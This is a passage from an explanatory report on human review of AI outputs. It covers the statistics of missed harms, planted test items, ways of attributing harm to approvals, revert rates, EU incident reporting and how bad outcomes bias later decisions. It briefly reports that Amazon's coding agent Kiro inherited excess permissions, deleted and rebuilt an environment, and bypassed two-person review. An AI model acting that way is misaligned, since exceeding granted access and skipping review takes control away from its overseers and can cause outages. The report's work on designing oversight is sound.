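where m is the expected number. For 1.2 this is 30%. A reviewer who misses twice as many, 12 a month, can expect 2.4 visible harms and will hear about none 9% of the time. A quiet month is therefore some evidence of good work, but not much. If a manager thinks it equally likely that a reviewer misses six or 12 a month, one month without bad news raises the probability of six from 50% to only 77%.

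Reported harms are also an unreliable measure of a reviewer's skill. A reviewer who misses six a month will hear about two or more of them in about a third of months. A bonus for the fewest visible harms would mostly reward luck. Among the company's ten equally skilled reviewers, about three would have no visible harms in a typical month, and there would be a 29% chance that at least one had four or more.

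More time helps, but slowly. After six months, the better reviewer in this comparison would have about 14 visible harms and the worse one about 27. If the company classed anyone with 20 or more as the worse kind, it would still misclassify about 6% of reviewers of each kind. The developer may also have replaced the AI model by then.

Reviewers learn almost nothing about the rarest harms from experience. If a reviewer has approved n outputs and none has done harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. A reviewer who approves 11,244 outputs in a year with no known harm can rule out a rate above roughly one in 3,700, assuming every harm would have come to light. If only half would have, the limit is about one in 1,900. A reviewer could work for years without a known harm and still have no good evidence about a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 approvals.

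### Planting test items with known answers

Reviewers who rarely see harmful outputs may also become worse at catching them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled suggest that feedback after every trial may add to the problem.

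Airports use a partial remedy called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. A company could similarly plant harmful outputs among those its reviewers check, provided the software stops any that the reviewer approves from taking effect. The feedback can arrive within seconds, it doesn't depend on a victim's complaint, and the company can decide how often it comes. Reviewers also learn when they correctly reject a harmful output, which they otherwise almost never hear about.

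Experiments suggest that a short period with many targets can help. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested several ways to reduce misses in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Most failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short retraining periods in which targets were common and people received full feedback. The retraining kept people's criterion for reporting a target at a better level when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

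The team's *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013) tested this on 125 screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. Threats were rare in the first three blocks. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat and screeners received feedback. Threats were rare again in the fifth, but screeners detected more of them than in the first three blocks and were more willing to say a bag contained a threat. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of ordinary work.

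The company could add 50 harmful and 50 harmless test items to each reviewer's monthly 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who catches 70% of harmful outputs would catch about 35 of the planted ones. The estimate of that reviewer's catch rate would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points after one month and seven points after three months. One or two visible misses would give a far less precise estimate. If every test item were harmful, reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting anything that looked like a test, and the company could not measure their false alarms.

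Test items also affect decisions about real outputs. They would raise the share of harmful items in the queue from 2% to 6.4%. If reviewers adjusted fully to the new share, without getting any better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, their criterion would fall from 0.56 to about zero. Each month they would catch 172 real harmful outputs instead of 140, but also raise about 1,350 false alarms instead of 490. That is 27 extra false alarms for each extra catch. People probably adjust less than this, but the company should account for this effect when choosing the number of test items.

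The main objection is that planted items differ from real ones. Someone has to invent them or recognise them as harmful, so they represent kinds of harm the company already knows about. They may also be easier to catch. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted harmful outputs but only 70% of real ones, and the company has correctly estimated from a sample of rejections that they make 140 real catches a month. If it applied the 90% rate to real outputs, it would conclude that reviewers miss about 16 harmful outputs a month, when they actually miss 60. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, perhaps because the planted outputs use an odd customer name or a writing style that the AI never produces. Their scores then improve while they continue to miss real harms.

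The company can check for this by mixing planted and real outputs and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, the planted outputs should be made more realistic. Real misses from earlier months, with names and dates changed, make more realistic tests. But most of the misses the company knows about come from reports, and in the example 80% of those visible after a month are severe. To give reviewers practice with minor harms, the company would have to add some misses its specialists found by re-examining approvals.

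## When can a harm be attributed to one review decision?

A company can best attribute a harm to one review decision when rejecting the output would have prevented the harm. Often that isn't clear. A colleague might have approved the same output an hour later, or a failed backup might have contributed as much as the approval did. A reviewer can also cause a harm without having made a mistake. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have developed tests for such cases, and software engineers have methods for tracing faults to their origin, but little of this work concerns people who review AI outputs. The closest experiment is a small study of how players of a strategy game responded to bad results.

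### Would a rejection have prevented the harm?

The usual starting point is the but-for test: an approval caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for the approval. In the database example, a reviewer approved the deletion of 4,000 customer records, and some invoices disappeared. The approval passes the test only if a rejection would have kept the invoices safe. It might not have:

- The agent could have submitted the same deletion again, and another reviewer could have approved it.
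- An engineer who wanted the duplicates gone could have run the deletion by hand.
- The agent could have proposed an equivalent, such as merging the records, with the same effect on the invoices.

The example company's reviewers approve 30% of the harmful outputs they see (60 of 200). If every rejected output came back once, to a randomly chosen colleague, a rejection would prevent the harm less than 70% of the time, because an output that fooled one reviewer is more likely than average to fool the next.

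Suppose 50 of the 200 harmful outputs look harmless, and reviewers approve 90% of those but only 10% of the other 150. They still miss 60 in total (45 + 15), but three-quarters of the misses now come from the harmless-looking group. A colleague would also have approved about 70% of the missed outputs, so having a colleague review them instead would have prevented only about 30% of these harms.

The company can investigate this for a particular miss by putting the output among the ordinary work of several other reviewers, without mentioning what happened, and counting how many approve it. As with planted test items, the software has to stop the copies from taking effect. If eight in ten approve the output, the company has learned more about its approval screen or its training than about the original reviewer.

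### When several reviewers approve

Some companies require two approvals for risky actions, and the but-for test can give odd results when several people review the same output. If both approvals are required and both reviewers approve a harmful output, both approvals pass the test, because either reviewer could have stopped it. If one approval is enough, neither passes, because the other would have released the output anyway. Likewise, none passes when three reviewers approve and only two approvals are needed. In the last two cases, the test implies that nobody caused the harm, although the reviewers let it through together.

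Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the decision. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. A decision that was not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

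The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, is a way to split one harm among the people who contributed to it. Imagine that the approvals arrive one at a time, in random order. A reviewer's share is the chance that their approval is the one that releases the output. In symbols,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of reviewers, the sum runs over every possible group S of the other reviewers (including the empty one), and v is 1 if a group's approvals are enough to release the output and 0 if they aren't.

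If two reviewers must both approve an output, the second approval releases it, and each reviewer comes second in half of the possible orders. If either approval is enough, the first one releases it, and each reviewer comes first in half of the orders. If two of three reviewers must approve, the second approval again releases the output, and each reviewer comes second in two of the six orders.

| All reviewers approve | Passes the but-for test? | Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | Shapley value |
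|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, both approvals required | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two reviewers, either approval enough | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three reviewers, two approvals enough | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With two reviewers, the Shapley value is one half whether it takes one rejection or two to block an output, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer could have prevented the harm alone. Reviewers would want to know this, and it can be read from their responsibility, which is 1 if they could have prevented the harm alone and 1/2 if a colleague also had to reject the output.

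For counting misses, however, the Shapley value works better because its shares always add up to one harm, while the responsibilities in the table add up to 2, 1 and 1.5. If two mandatory reviewers both let through the month's 60 missed outputs and the company recorded a full miss for each reviewer every time, the records would show 120 misses.

The Shapley value also depends on which parties the company includes. When either reviewer's approval is enough, each reviewer's share is 1/2. If the company also includes the AI system, because the harm could not have happened without its output, the AI's share is 2/3 and each reviewer's share drops to 1/6. Chockler and Halpern's measure still gives each reviewer 1/2. A company that reports shares should say which parties it included.

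Attribution also depends on timing. Suppose either approval is enough, the first reviewer approves at 9:00, the output takes effect immediately, and the second reviewer approves at 9:05. The second approval changes nothing. In a similar case from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Billy's responsibility is 0, although his rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown hers. Suzy's is 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the model includes a situation in which Billy throws accurately but misses. A Shapley calculation based only on the approval rule would give each reviewer 1/2.

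*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. The test treats something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. When two reviewers approve simultaneously and either approval is enough for the result, both approvals count as causes under this test.

Halpern also considers a refinement that accounts for what is normal, because normality is known to affect what people call a cause. Reviewers at the example company approve 94% of outputs, so an investigator might overlook an approval as routine and name something rarer as the cause, such as the failed backup, even if the harm depended equally on both.

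### Causing a harm and being at fault for it

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on what actually happened, from blame, which depends on what the person had reason to expect beforehand. They define the degree of blame as an average of the responsibility the person would have in each situation they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought it was:

blame = Σ P(situation) × responsibility in that situation

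They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. After they fire, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose ten reviewers each approve a bulk deletion that has a one in ten chance of destroying invoices, and only one of the deletions does so. The reviewer who approved that deletion has a responsibility of 1 for the loss, but the other nine took the same risk. If the company tells only that reviewer about the loss, the others miss a lesson that applies equally to them.

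A degree of blame does not determine whether anyone was at fault, because approving a risky output can still be the right decision. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which both matter for moral judgements. To decide whether someone was at fault, the company also needs a standard, such as the 25% threshold for rejection in the earlier examples.

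It also has to decide whose knowledge counts. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient who has high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about this side effect, their degree of blame is 0 based on what they actually believed, but it is high if the side effect is well documented and they should have checked. Someone could also calculate it from what the doctor believes after the death, when the drug has become a much more likely explanation.

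For a reviewer, the three answers might look like this:

| Knowledge used | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer believed when approving | 1% |
| What they would have believed after opening the attached files, as the procedure required | 60% |
| What everyone believes after the invoices have disappeared | Nearly 100% |

The difference between the first two rows is useful process feedback because it shows that the reviewer needs to open the attached files. The third row is not a basis for finding fault, because nobody had that information at the time. Reviewers who expect the company to judge them by that information have a reason to reject outputs defensively.

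Investigators who look no further than the approval can also blame a reviewer who had little power to prevent the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, because they absorb the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails.

Reviewers of AI outputs are at risk of this because their names are on the last approval before the harm. If the company gives them 20 seconds per output and a screen that doesn't show the invoices, their approval may pass the but-for test and still be what almost any competent person would have done. The company can check whether other reviewers would also approve the output by slipping it into colleagues' work, as described above, with the same screen and time limit.

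### Harms that build up over many approvals

Some harms come from a series of approvals that were each acceptable. Suppose a hospital's AI agent asks for access to one more table of patient data every week, and each request is reasonable. Any eight of the tables together are enough to identify the patients. After 12 approvals, somebody uses the agent's access to do so.

No single approval passes the but-for test, because the other 11 tables would have been enough to cause the harm. An approval would make the difference only if four of the others were changed to rejections, so each has a responsibility of 1/5. Each has a Shapley value of 1/12. If the harm had happened right after the eighth approval, all eight would have passed the but-for test. Even then, only the eighth reviewer could have seen that the limit was near, and only if the screen listed the seven earlier approvals.

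Telling 12 reviewers that they contributed to a privacy breach would teach them little and might make them suspicious of ordinary requests. Before deciding, they need to see a running total of what has already been approved, a problem that at least one interface study has examined. The person who designed the approval process needs the feedback more than the reviewers do.

### How people misplace the cause

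Even when one decision matters more than the others, people may correct a different one. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval strategy game. The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. Each participant commanded five aircraft and had up to seven minutes to damage the enemy's carrier while protecting their own. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many to use in attack. Participants had 30 seconds to enter their own numbers. After two practice rounds, they played six games and saw a final score at the end of each.

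Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Participants did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defensive adviser's strategy was to send them immediately and together. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet participants who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Participants also shifted further towards caution after very bad results than after very good ones, but there was no clear difference for milder results.

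Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants struggled to identify which decision, and which adviser's recommendations, they needed to correct. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited:

- With 26 participants and six games each, there are at most 130 changes from one game to the next to analyse, and those from the same person are not independent.
- The researchers asked participants about the advisers' mistakes but did not analyse the answers. They inferred what people blamed from what they changed.
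- They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, and they acknowledge that it may not be optimal.
- No group received feedback after every decision, so the experiment can't show that delay caused the misplaced corrections. A running score was also visible during play, so the outcome was not completely hidden until the end.

The participants took advice rather than approving or rejecting outputs, but reviewers of AI agents face a similar problem. An agent might ask for ten approvals during one task. If the reviewer learns only that the task ended badly, they may become stricter about the step that is easiest to change. The feedback should identify which request, if any, the reviewer could have rejected to prevent the harm.

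### Tracing a software fault to the change that introduced it

Software companies can often trace harm better than other companies because their version-control systems record who changed each line of code and when. The best-known method for using these records is the SZZ algorithm, which takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, describes how it matches fixes with bug reports and filters the results. The whole procedure has three steps:

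1. Find the changes that fixed a bug, by matching the recorded changes (called commits) with reports in the company's bug tracker.
2. For each fix, take the lines of code that it removed or altered, and look up which earlier commits last touched those lines. These are the suspects.
3. Discard suspects made after somebody had already reported the bug, unless there is evidence that they were partial fixes or that they introduced a different bug.

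Developers usually submit changes for review in a bundle called a pull request. To give a reviewer feedback, the company must also look up which pull request contained the suspect change and who approved it.

The method can miss the commit that caused the fault. If a program destroyed invoices because it never checked for them, the fix may add a check without changing any existing line, so the second step has nothing to trace. The Linux study also lists cases in which the fix and the fault are in different files, and cases in which the filters discard the right commit because it served several purposes. The method can also identify the wrong commit, such as one that only changed the spacing of a faulty line.

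How often SZZ makes such errors depends on the code, the version of the algorithm and how researchers decide which answer is right. According to the Linux study, researchers who did not develop a project may misjudge which commit introduced a bug. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, avoided much of this problem by testing several versions of SZZ on fixes in which the developers had named the commit responsible. But developers may be more likely to name the commit when it is easy to find, so such a test could overstate how well SZZ works on harder cases.

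In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) argue that an overall accuracy score from real projects doesn't show why a tool fails, because each case mixes several possible reasons. They generate artificial code histories whose faults have known origins, covering 279 scenarios in 17 categories. They also compare each tool with 26 naive rules, one of which always picks the second commit.

A company therefore shouldn't assume that a published error rate applies to its own code. It can test the method on past faults whose origins its developers know. Suppose it does this for 100 faults, each introduced by a different commit, and SZZ flags 120 commits, 72 of them correctly. It has found the source of 72% of the faults, but 40% of the commits it flagged are wrong. If the company sent out feedback automatically, two messages in five would wrongly tell a reviewer that a commit they approved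 had caused a fault, so an engineer should check each result first.

### What revert rates show

Counting reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, is much simpler than tracing faults. A rise in reverts may mean that reviewers are letting more bad code through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure at a software company that had set out to double its output of pull requests with AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

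Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly.

He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems reasonable because developers would probably have had to undo more code if reviewers had started approving a great deal of broken code. They also found that in the one or two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a pull request for a bug fix in the same repository than one for a new feature.

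The revert rate can't show whether particular approvals were mistakes, because it counts the pull requests that undo earlier changes, not the ones that are later undone. He et al. report that AI-authored pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts than others by the same author in the same month. This result doesn't show whether AI-authored code was reverted less often.

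The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that started with 1,000 pull requests, 20 of them reverts, would now have 1,800, 28 of them reverts. Its revert rate would fall from 2% to 1.6% even though it was undoing 40% more changes. The rate also omits faults that developers repair with a new change or haven't found yet.

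Reverts become more useful when the company links each one to the change it undid. This is often easy in Git, the most widely used version-control system, because the standard revert message includes the identifier of the original commit. The company can then calculate the share of each month's approved changes that developers later undid, and show each reviewer which of those changes they had approved. It still has to ask why developers undid each change, since they also do this when plans change.

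Sometimes a harm is traced to a pull request with no recorded reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review activity on 61% of them. Someone may still have inspected these pull requests, as the paper points out, because maintainers can read code without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more review in a sample of 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for those with AI use was typically eight percentage points lower. The two studies covered different repositories and defined review differently, so their results don't contradict each other.

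A record of a review may not include the reviewer's reasons. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that researchers can recover some reasons from what people wrote during a review. But about half of the pull requests in He and colleagues' study received an approval with no written comment, so an investigator would have little to read.

### AI-written changes that passed review

There seems to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI-written change clearly passed human review and then caused an outage. Companies rarely publish their approval records, so we can't infer much from this about how often it happens. The closest case is a financial loss at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform, in February 2026.

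According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a Moonwell contributor submitted a pull request that listed the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The pull request contained an error in the software that supplies Moonwell's prices. The software took the exchange rate between the token cbETH and another cryptocurrency, ether, but didn't convert it to dollars, so the platform priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Borrowers lost 1,096 tokens they had put up as collateral, and the platform was left with $1.78 million in bad debt.

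*Moonwell*, from the trade site Rekt, describes three checks before the change took effect: an automated review by the AI tool Copilot, a human review, and a vote of the platform's members, with 99.1% in favour. The human reviewer's approval passes the but-for test if a rejection would have led the contributor to correct the formula. Each individual vote almost certainly fails the test. For example, if 1,000 equal votes had split 991 to 9 under simple majority rule, 490 other supporters would have had to switch before any one supporter's vote could change the result. Each supporter's responsibility would then be 1/491.

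Other causes explain the harm at least as well as the review decision does. Protos quotes industry figure Mikko Ohtamaa as saying that automated tests catch this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that Moonwell had no test for implausible prices. Monitoring detected the wrong price, but correcting it required five days of voting and waiting, during which borrowers continued to lose their tokens.

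The AI's part in the error is also open to dispute. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, treats the case as an AI incident because the model co-authored the faulty code. But Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said senior developers could have made the same mistake. If so, the same error might have reached the reviewer without AI involvement.

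Two sets of incidents at Amazon show that even the basic facts can be disputed. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026), which relies on a Financial Times report citing unnamed employees, describes a 13-hour outage in December 2025 that affected a system in mainland China. Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. The agent normally needed approval from two people, but it had inherited its operator's permissions, and a configuration error gave it more access than intended. On this account, the agent bypassed review, so it would be wrong to count the outage as a reviewer's miss.

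The other incidents were outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Fortune (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the outages it had reviewed involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether any reviewer could have prevented the outages.

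### The causal link in EU incident reports

The EU AI Act also requires a causal link, but between the AI system and the harm rather than between a reviewer's decision and the harm. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

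The word "indirectly" matters for human review. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, gives the example of a physician who relies on an AI system's incorrect analysis of medical data and harms a patient. It considers this a reportable incident even though the physician made the final decision. This is a vendor's interpretation, not a ruling, but it fits the wording. If it is correct, a provider could not avoid reporting an incident just because a human had approved the output.

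Under the EU AI Act, the provider doesn't need proof of a causal link before it reports an incident. It must report as soon as it has established a link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. Some incidents have shorter deadlines, down to two days according to the law firm Jones Walker. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that a provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

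A reasonable likelihood is a sensible standard for alerting an authority, which can investigate further. It is too low a standard for telling a reviewer that they let a harm through, because the reviewer may start deciding differently before anyone checks whether the message is correct.

The dates have changed since the law passed. The European Commission opened draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents for comment on 26 September 2025, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from the same day. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI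 Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty may not apply yet. Providers should check the amended text and whether final guidance has replaced the draft.

### What a decision record must hold

An investigator can answer the questions above only if the company recorded the necessary information when the reviewer made the decision. Most of this information is easy to save at the time and difficult or impossible to reconstruct later.

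| What to record | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| An identifier that stays with the output in every later log | Which approval released the action that did the harm |
| The exact output, the version of the AI system, and links to earlier submissions | Whether the agent had resubmitted something that another reviewer rejected |
| Everything on the approval screen, including warnings and attachments the reviewer opened | What the reviewer knew and what they could have known |
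| The reviewer, the decision, the time, and a short reason | Which approval came first, and what the reviewer was thinking before anyone knew the outcome |
| The approval rule and the other reviewers' decisions | Whether one rejection would have been enough |
| The permissions the agent actually had | Whether the action needed approval at all |
| Related approvals so far | Whether the harm built up over many decisions |
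| Later complaints, fixes and reverts | Whether an apparently safe approval was a miss |

Written reasons take the most time. At a minute per explanation, each of the company's reviewers would write for almost 17 hours a month to explain all 1,000 of their monthly decisions. They would probably start pasting in the same sentence. The company could instead ask for a reason whenever the reviewer is in doubt, and for a random 5% of the other decisions. The random sample matters because misses often come from outputs that raised no doubt.

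The company also needs to keep the records for longer than harm takes to surface. In the earlier example, 22% of the eventual reports arrive after three months, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days could not trace those harms to a decision. Anyone who corrects a record after a harm should add a dated note and leave the original entry in place, so that an investigator can still see what the reviewer knew at the time.

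## How does news of a harm change the next decisions?

People who learn that their decision ended in harm tend to avoid making the same decision again, at least for a while, even when the next case is quite different. The best evidence for this comes from doctors. Nobody seems to have measured the reaction in people who review AI outputs, so we don't know how strong it is or how long it lasts for them. Hearing about a harm also biases managers, who think worse of a decision that turned out badly. This gives reviewers a reason to reject outputs defensively.

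### Switching after a complicated birth

Manasvini Singh, a health economist, studied 86,345 births that 231 physicians attended at two academic hospitals over 21 years. According to UMass Amherst, where she works, physicians whose last vaginal delivery had complications were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to deliver the next baby by caesarean. After a complicated caesarean, they were 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally. The ranges come from different statistical models. Even the highest estimate for caesareans is small, equivalent to a rise in the caesarean rate from about 31% to 32%.

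Physicians seem to follow a win-stay/lose-shift rule, which AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions* describes as sticking with a strategy after a good result and switching after a bad one. The rule makes sense if the next case resembles the last, but two women who give birth one after the other under the same physician may have nothing in common.

The timing of the physicians' reactions makes it unlikely that they were learning something useful. In a commentary on the study, *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, Li and Colby (2021) point out that complications in the most recent delivery affected the next decision, but complications two, three or four deliveries earlier did not. The reaction was slightly stronger when the next birth came within 20 hours, and it disappeared when the births were more than 72 hours apart. A physician who had discovered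 something true about caesareans would be unlikely to forget it in three days. More experienced physicians switched more often than less experienced ones.

Li and Colby report that switching after a complication was associated with small increases in deaths of mothers or babies and in later outpatient visits. Singh explains in The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* that deaths were compared with those among patients whose physician had switched without a prior complication. This is better than a comparison with all other patients, but the two groups may still have differed in ways the records don't show.

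Singh also estimates that each hospital performed about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries a year. These numbers look too high because Singh seems to have applied the largest effects, 1.1% and 2.4%, to every birth, when only births that follow a complication can be affected. The hospitals averaged about 2,060 births each a year, and 1.1% and 2.4% of that are 23 and 49.

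Reacting to a bad outcome can be reasonable. Singh gives the example of physicians who order more tests after missing a diagnosis, which is an improvement if they had been ordering too few. A reviewer who hears that a deletion destroyed invoices should likewise start checking deletions for invoices. The findings on births suggest that the reviewer may also become stricter about the next output in the queue, whatever it is.

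### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

An obstetrician has to deliver the baby, whether vaginally or by caesarean, but a reviewer can either approve something and let it happen or reject it and stop it. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner. For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, warfarin makes a stroke less likely but serious bleeding more likely. A doctor can therefore see a patient harmed by taking the drug or by going without it.

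Choudhry and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, tested whether doctors in Ontario prescribed warfarin differently after a patient had a serious bleed while taking it or a stroke while not taking it. They studied 530 doctors who had a patient with a bleed and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation shortly before and after. For each doctor, they compared the last patient before the bleed with the first one after it. They did the same for 704 doctors who had a patient with a stroke.

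In the 90 days after a bleed, 42% of patients received warfarin, compared with 48% before it. The table shows the change as an odds ratio, which is the odds of receiving the drug after the harm divided by the odds before it. The odds are the chance of receiving the drug divided by the chance of not receiving it. A ratio of 1 means no change. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Days after the harm | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
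|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.00) | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.79) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.81) | 1.22 (0.96 to 1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97) | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.58) |

After a patient on warfarin had a bleed, doctors prescribed the drug less often to later patients for at least a year. After a patient not on warfarin had a stroke, their warfarin prescribing showed no clear change, even though the data included more than twice as many of these strokes (8,720) as bleeds on warfarin (3,921). More than 90% of the patients they saw afterwards were at high risk of a stroke. Their prescribing of ACE inhibitors, another type of heart drug, didn't change after either event, so the doctors had not become wary of prescribing in general.

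Choudhry and colleagues offer two explanations. A dramatic bleed is easy to remember, which makes bleeding seem more likely than it is. Doctors may also regret harm more when it follows from something they did than from something they didn't do.

The finding about strokes is less certain than the finding about bleeds. With 704 pairs of patients (1,408 people), the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise in the odds, but they would have needed about 5,000 patients to detect a 15% rise. The estimates for the second half of the year are above 1, so some doctors may have reacted to strokes late and weakly. The contrast with bleeds is clearest three to six months after the harm.

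*Assessing the impact of colonoscopy complications on use of colonoscopy* (Keating, O’Malley and colleagues, 2017) found a much smaller reaction to harm from colonoscopy, a bowel examination that can detect cancer early. The study followed 30,704 US physicians, of whom 4,864 had a patient who suffered a serious bleed or a perforated bowel after the procedure. In the second quarter after the event, those physicians' other patients had 2.1% fewer colonoscopies than expected (95% interval 0.8% to 3.4%). By the fourth quarter the difference was gone. The average physician's patients had about 2.5 colonoscopies a quarter, so the drop amounts to one fewer colonoscopy for every 19 physicians affected.

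Keating and colleagues found no drop in mammograms, which a bowel injury should not affect, and no drop among other physicians in the same practice. Only physicians below the median age of about 50 reacted, and their patients had 5.1% fewer colonoscopies in the second quarter. In the delivery room, by contrast, experienced physicians reacted more, so a company can't assume that its senior reviewers will be steadier than its new ones.

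Keating and colleagues studied only harm from a procedure that was performed. To test whether such harm affects later decisions more than harm from not acting, they would also have needed to study physicians whose patients had a cancer that nobody had looked for. The warfarin study is therefore the only one of the three that tests this directly.

For a reviewer, a miss is like the bleed, and a false alarm that hurts a customer is like the stroke. If reviewers react as the Ontario doctors did, a miss will make them stricter, but an equally harmful false alarm will not make them more lenient.

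The three reactions lasted from three days to a year, possibly because new experience arrives faster in some jobs than in others. An obstetrician soon attends another birth, but a doctor who prescribes less warfarin sees fewer patients do well on it, as in the hot stove effect. A reviewer who handles 1,000 varied outputs a month may recover quickly in general but remain wary of one rare type, such as bulk deletions.

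### What the extra caution costs

In the running example, each reviewer handles 1,000 outputs a month, 20 of them harmful. Suppose one reviewer hears about a miss and becomes stricter for a month without getting any better at recognizing harm. In the second and third rows of the table, the odds of approval fall by as much as the odds of a warfarin prescription did. In the last row, the reviewer decides to halve their misses. All three reactions are assumptions, because nobody has measured the real one.

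| Reviewer's reaction (assumed) | Criterion | Catches | Misses | False alarms | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 49 | – |
| Odds of approval fall by 21% | 0.43 | 14.9 | 5.1 | 64 | 17 |
| Odds of approval fall by 40% | 0.28 | 15.8 | 4.2 | 85 | 20 |
| Misses halved | 0.05 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 126 | 26 |

Each additional harmful output the reviewer catches brings more false alarms than the one before, because the reviewer blocks the most suspicious outputs first and then moves on to ones that look nearly normal. In the third row, the reviewer blocks 36 more harmless outputs to stop about two more harmful ones.

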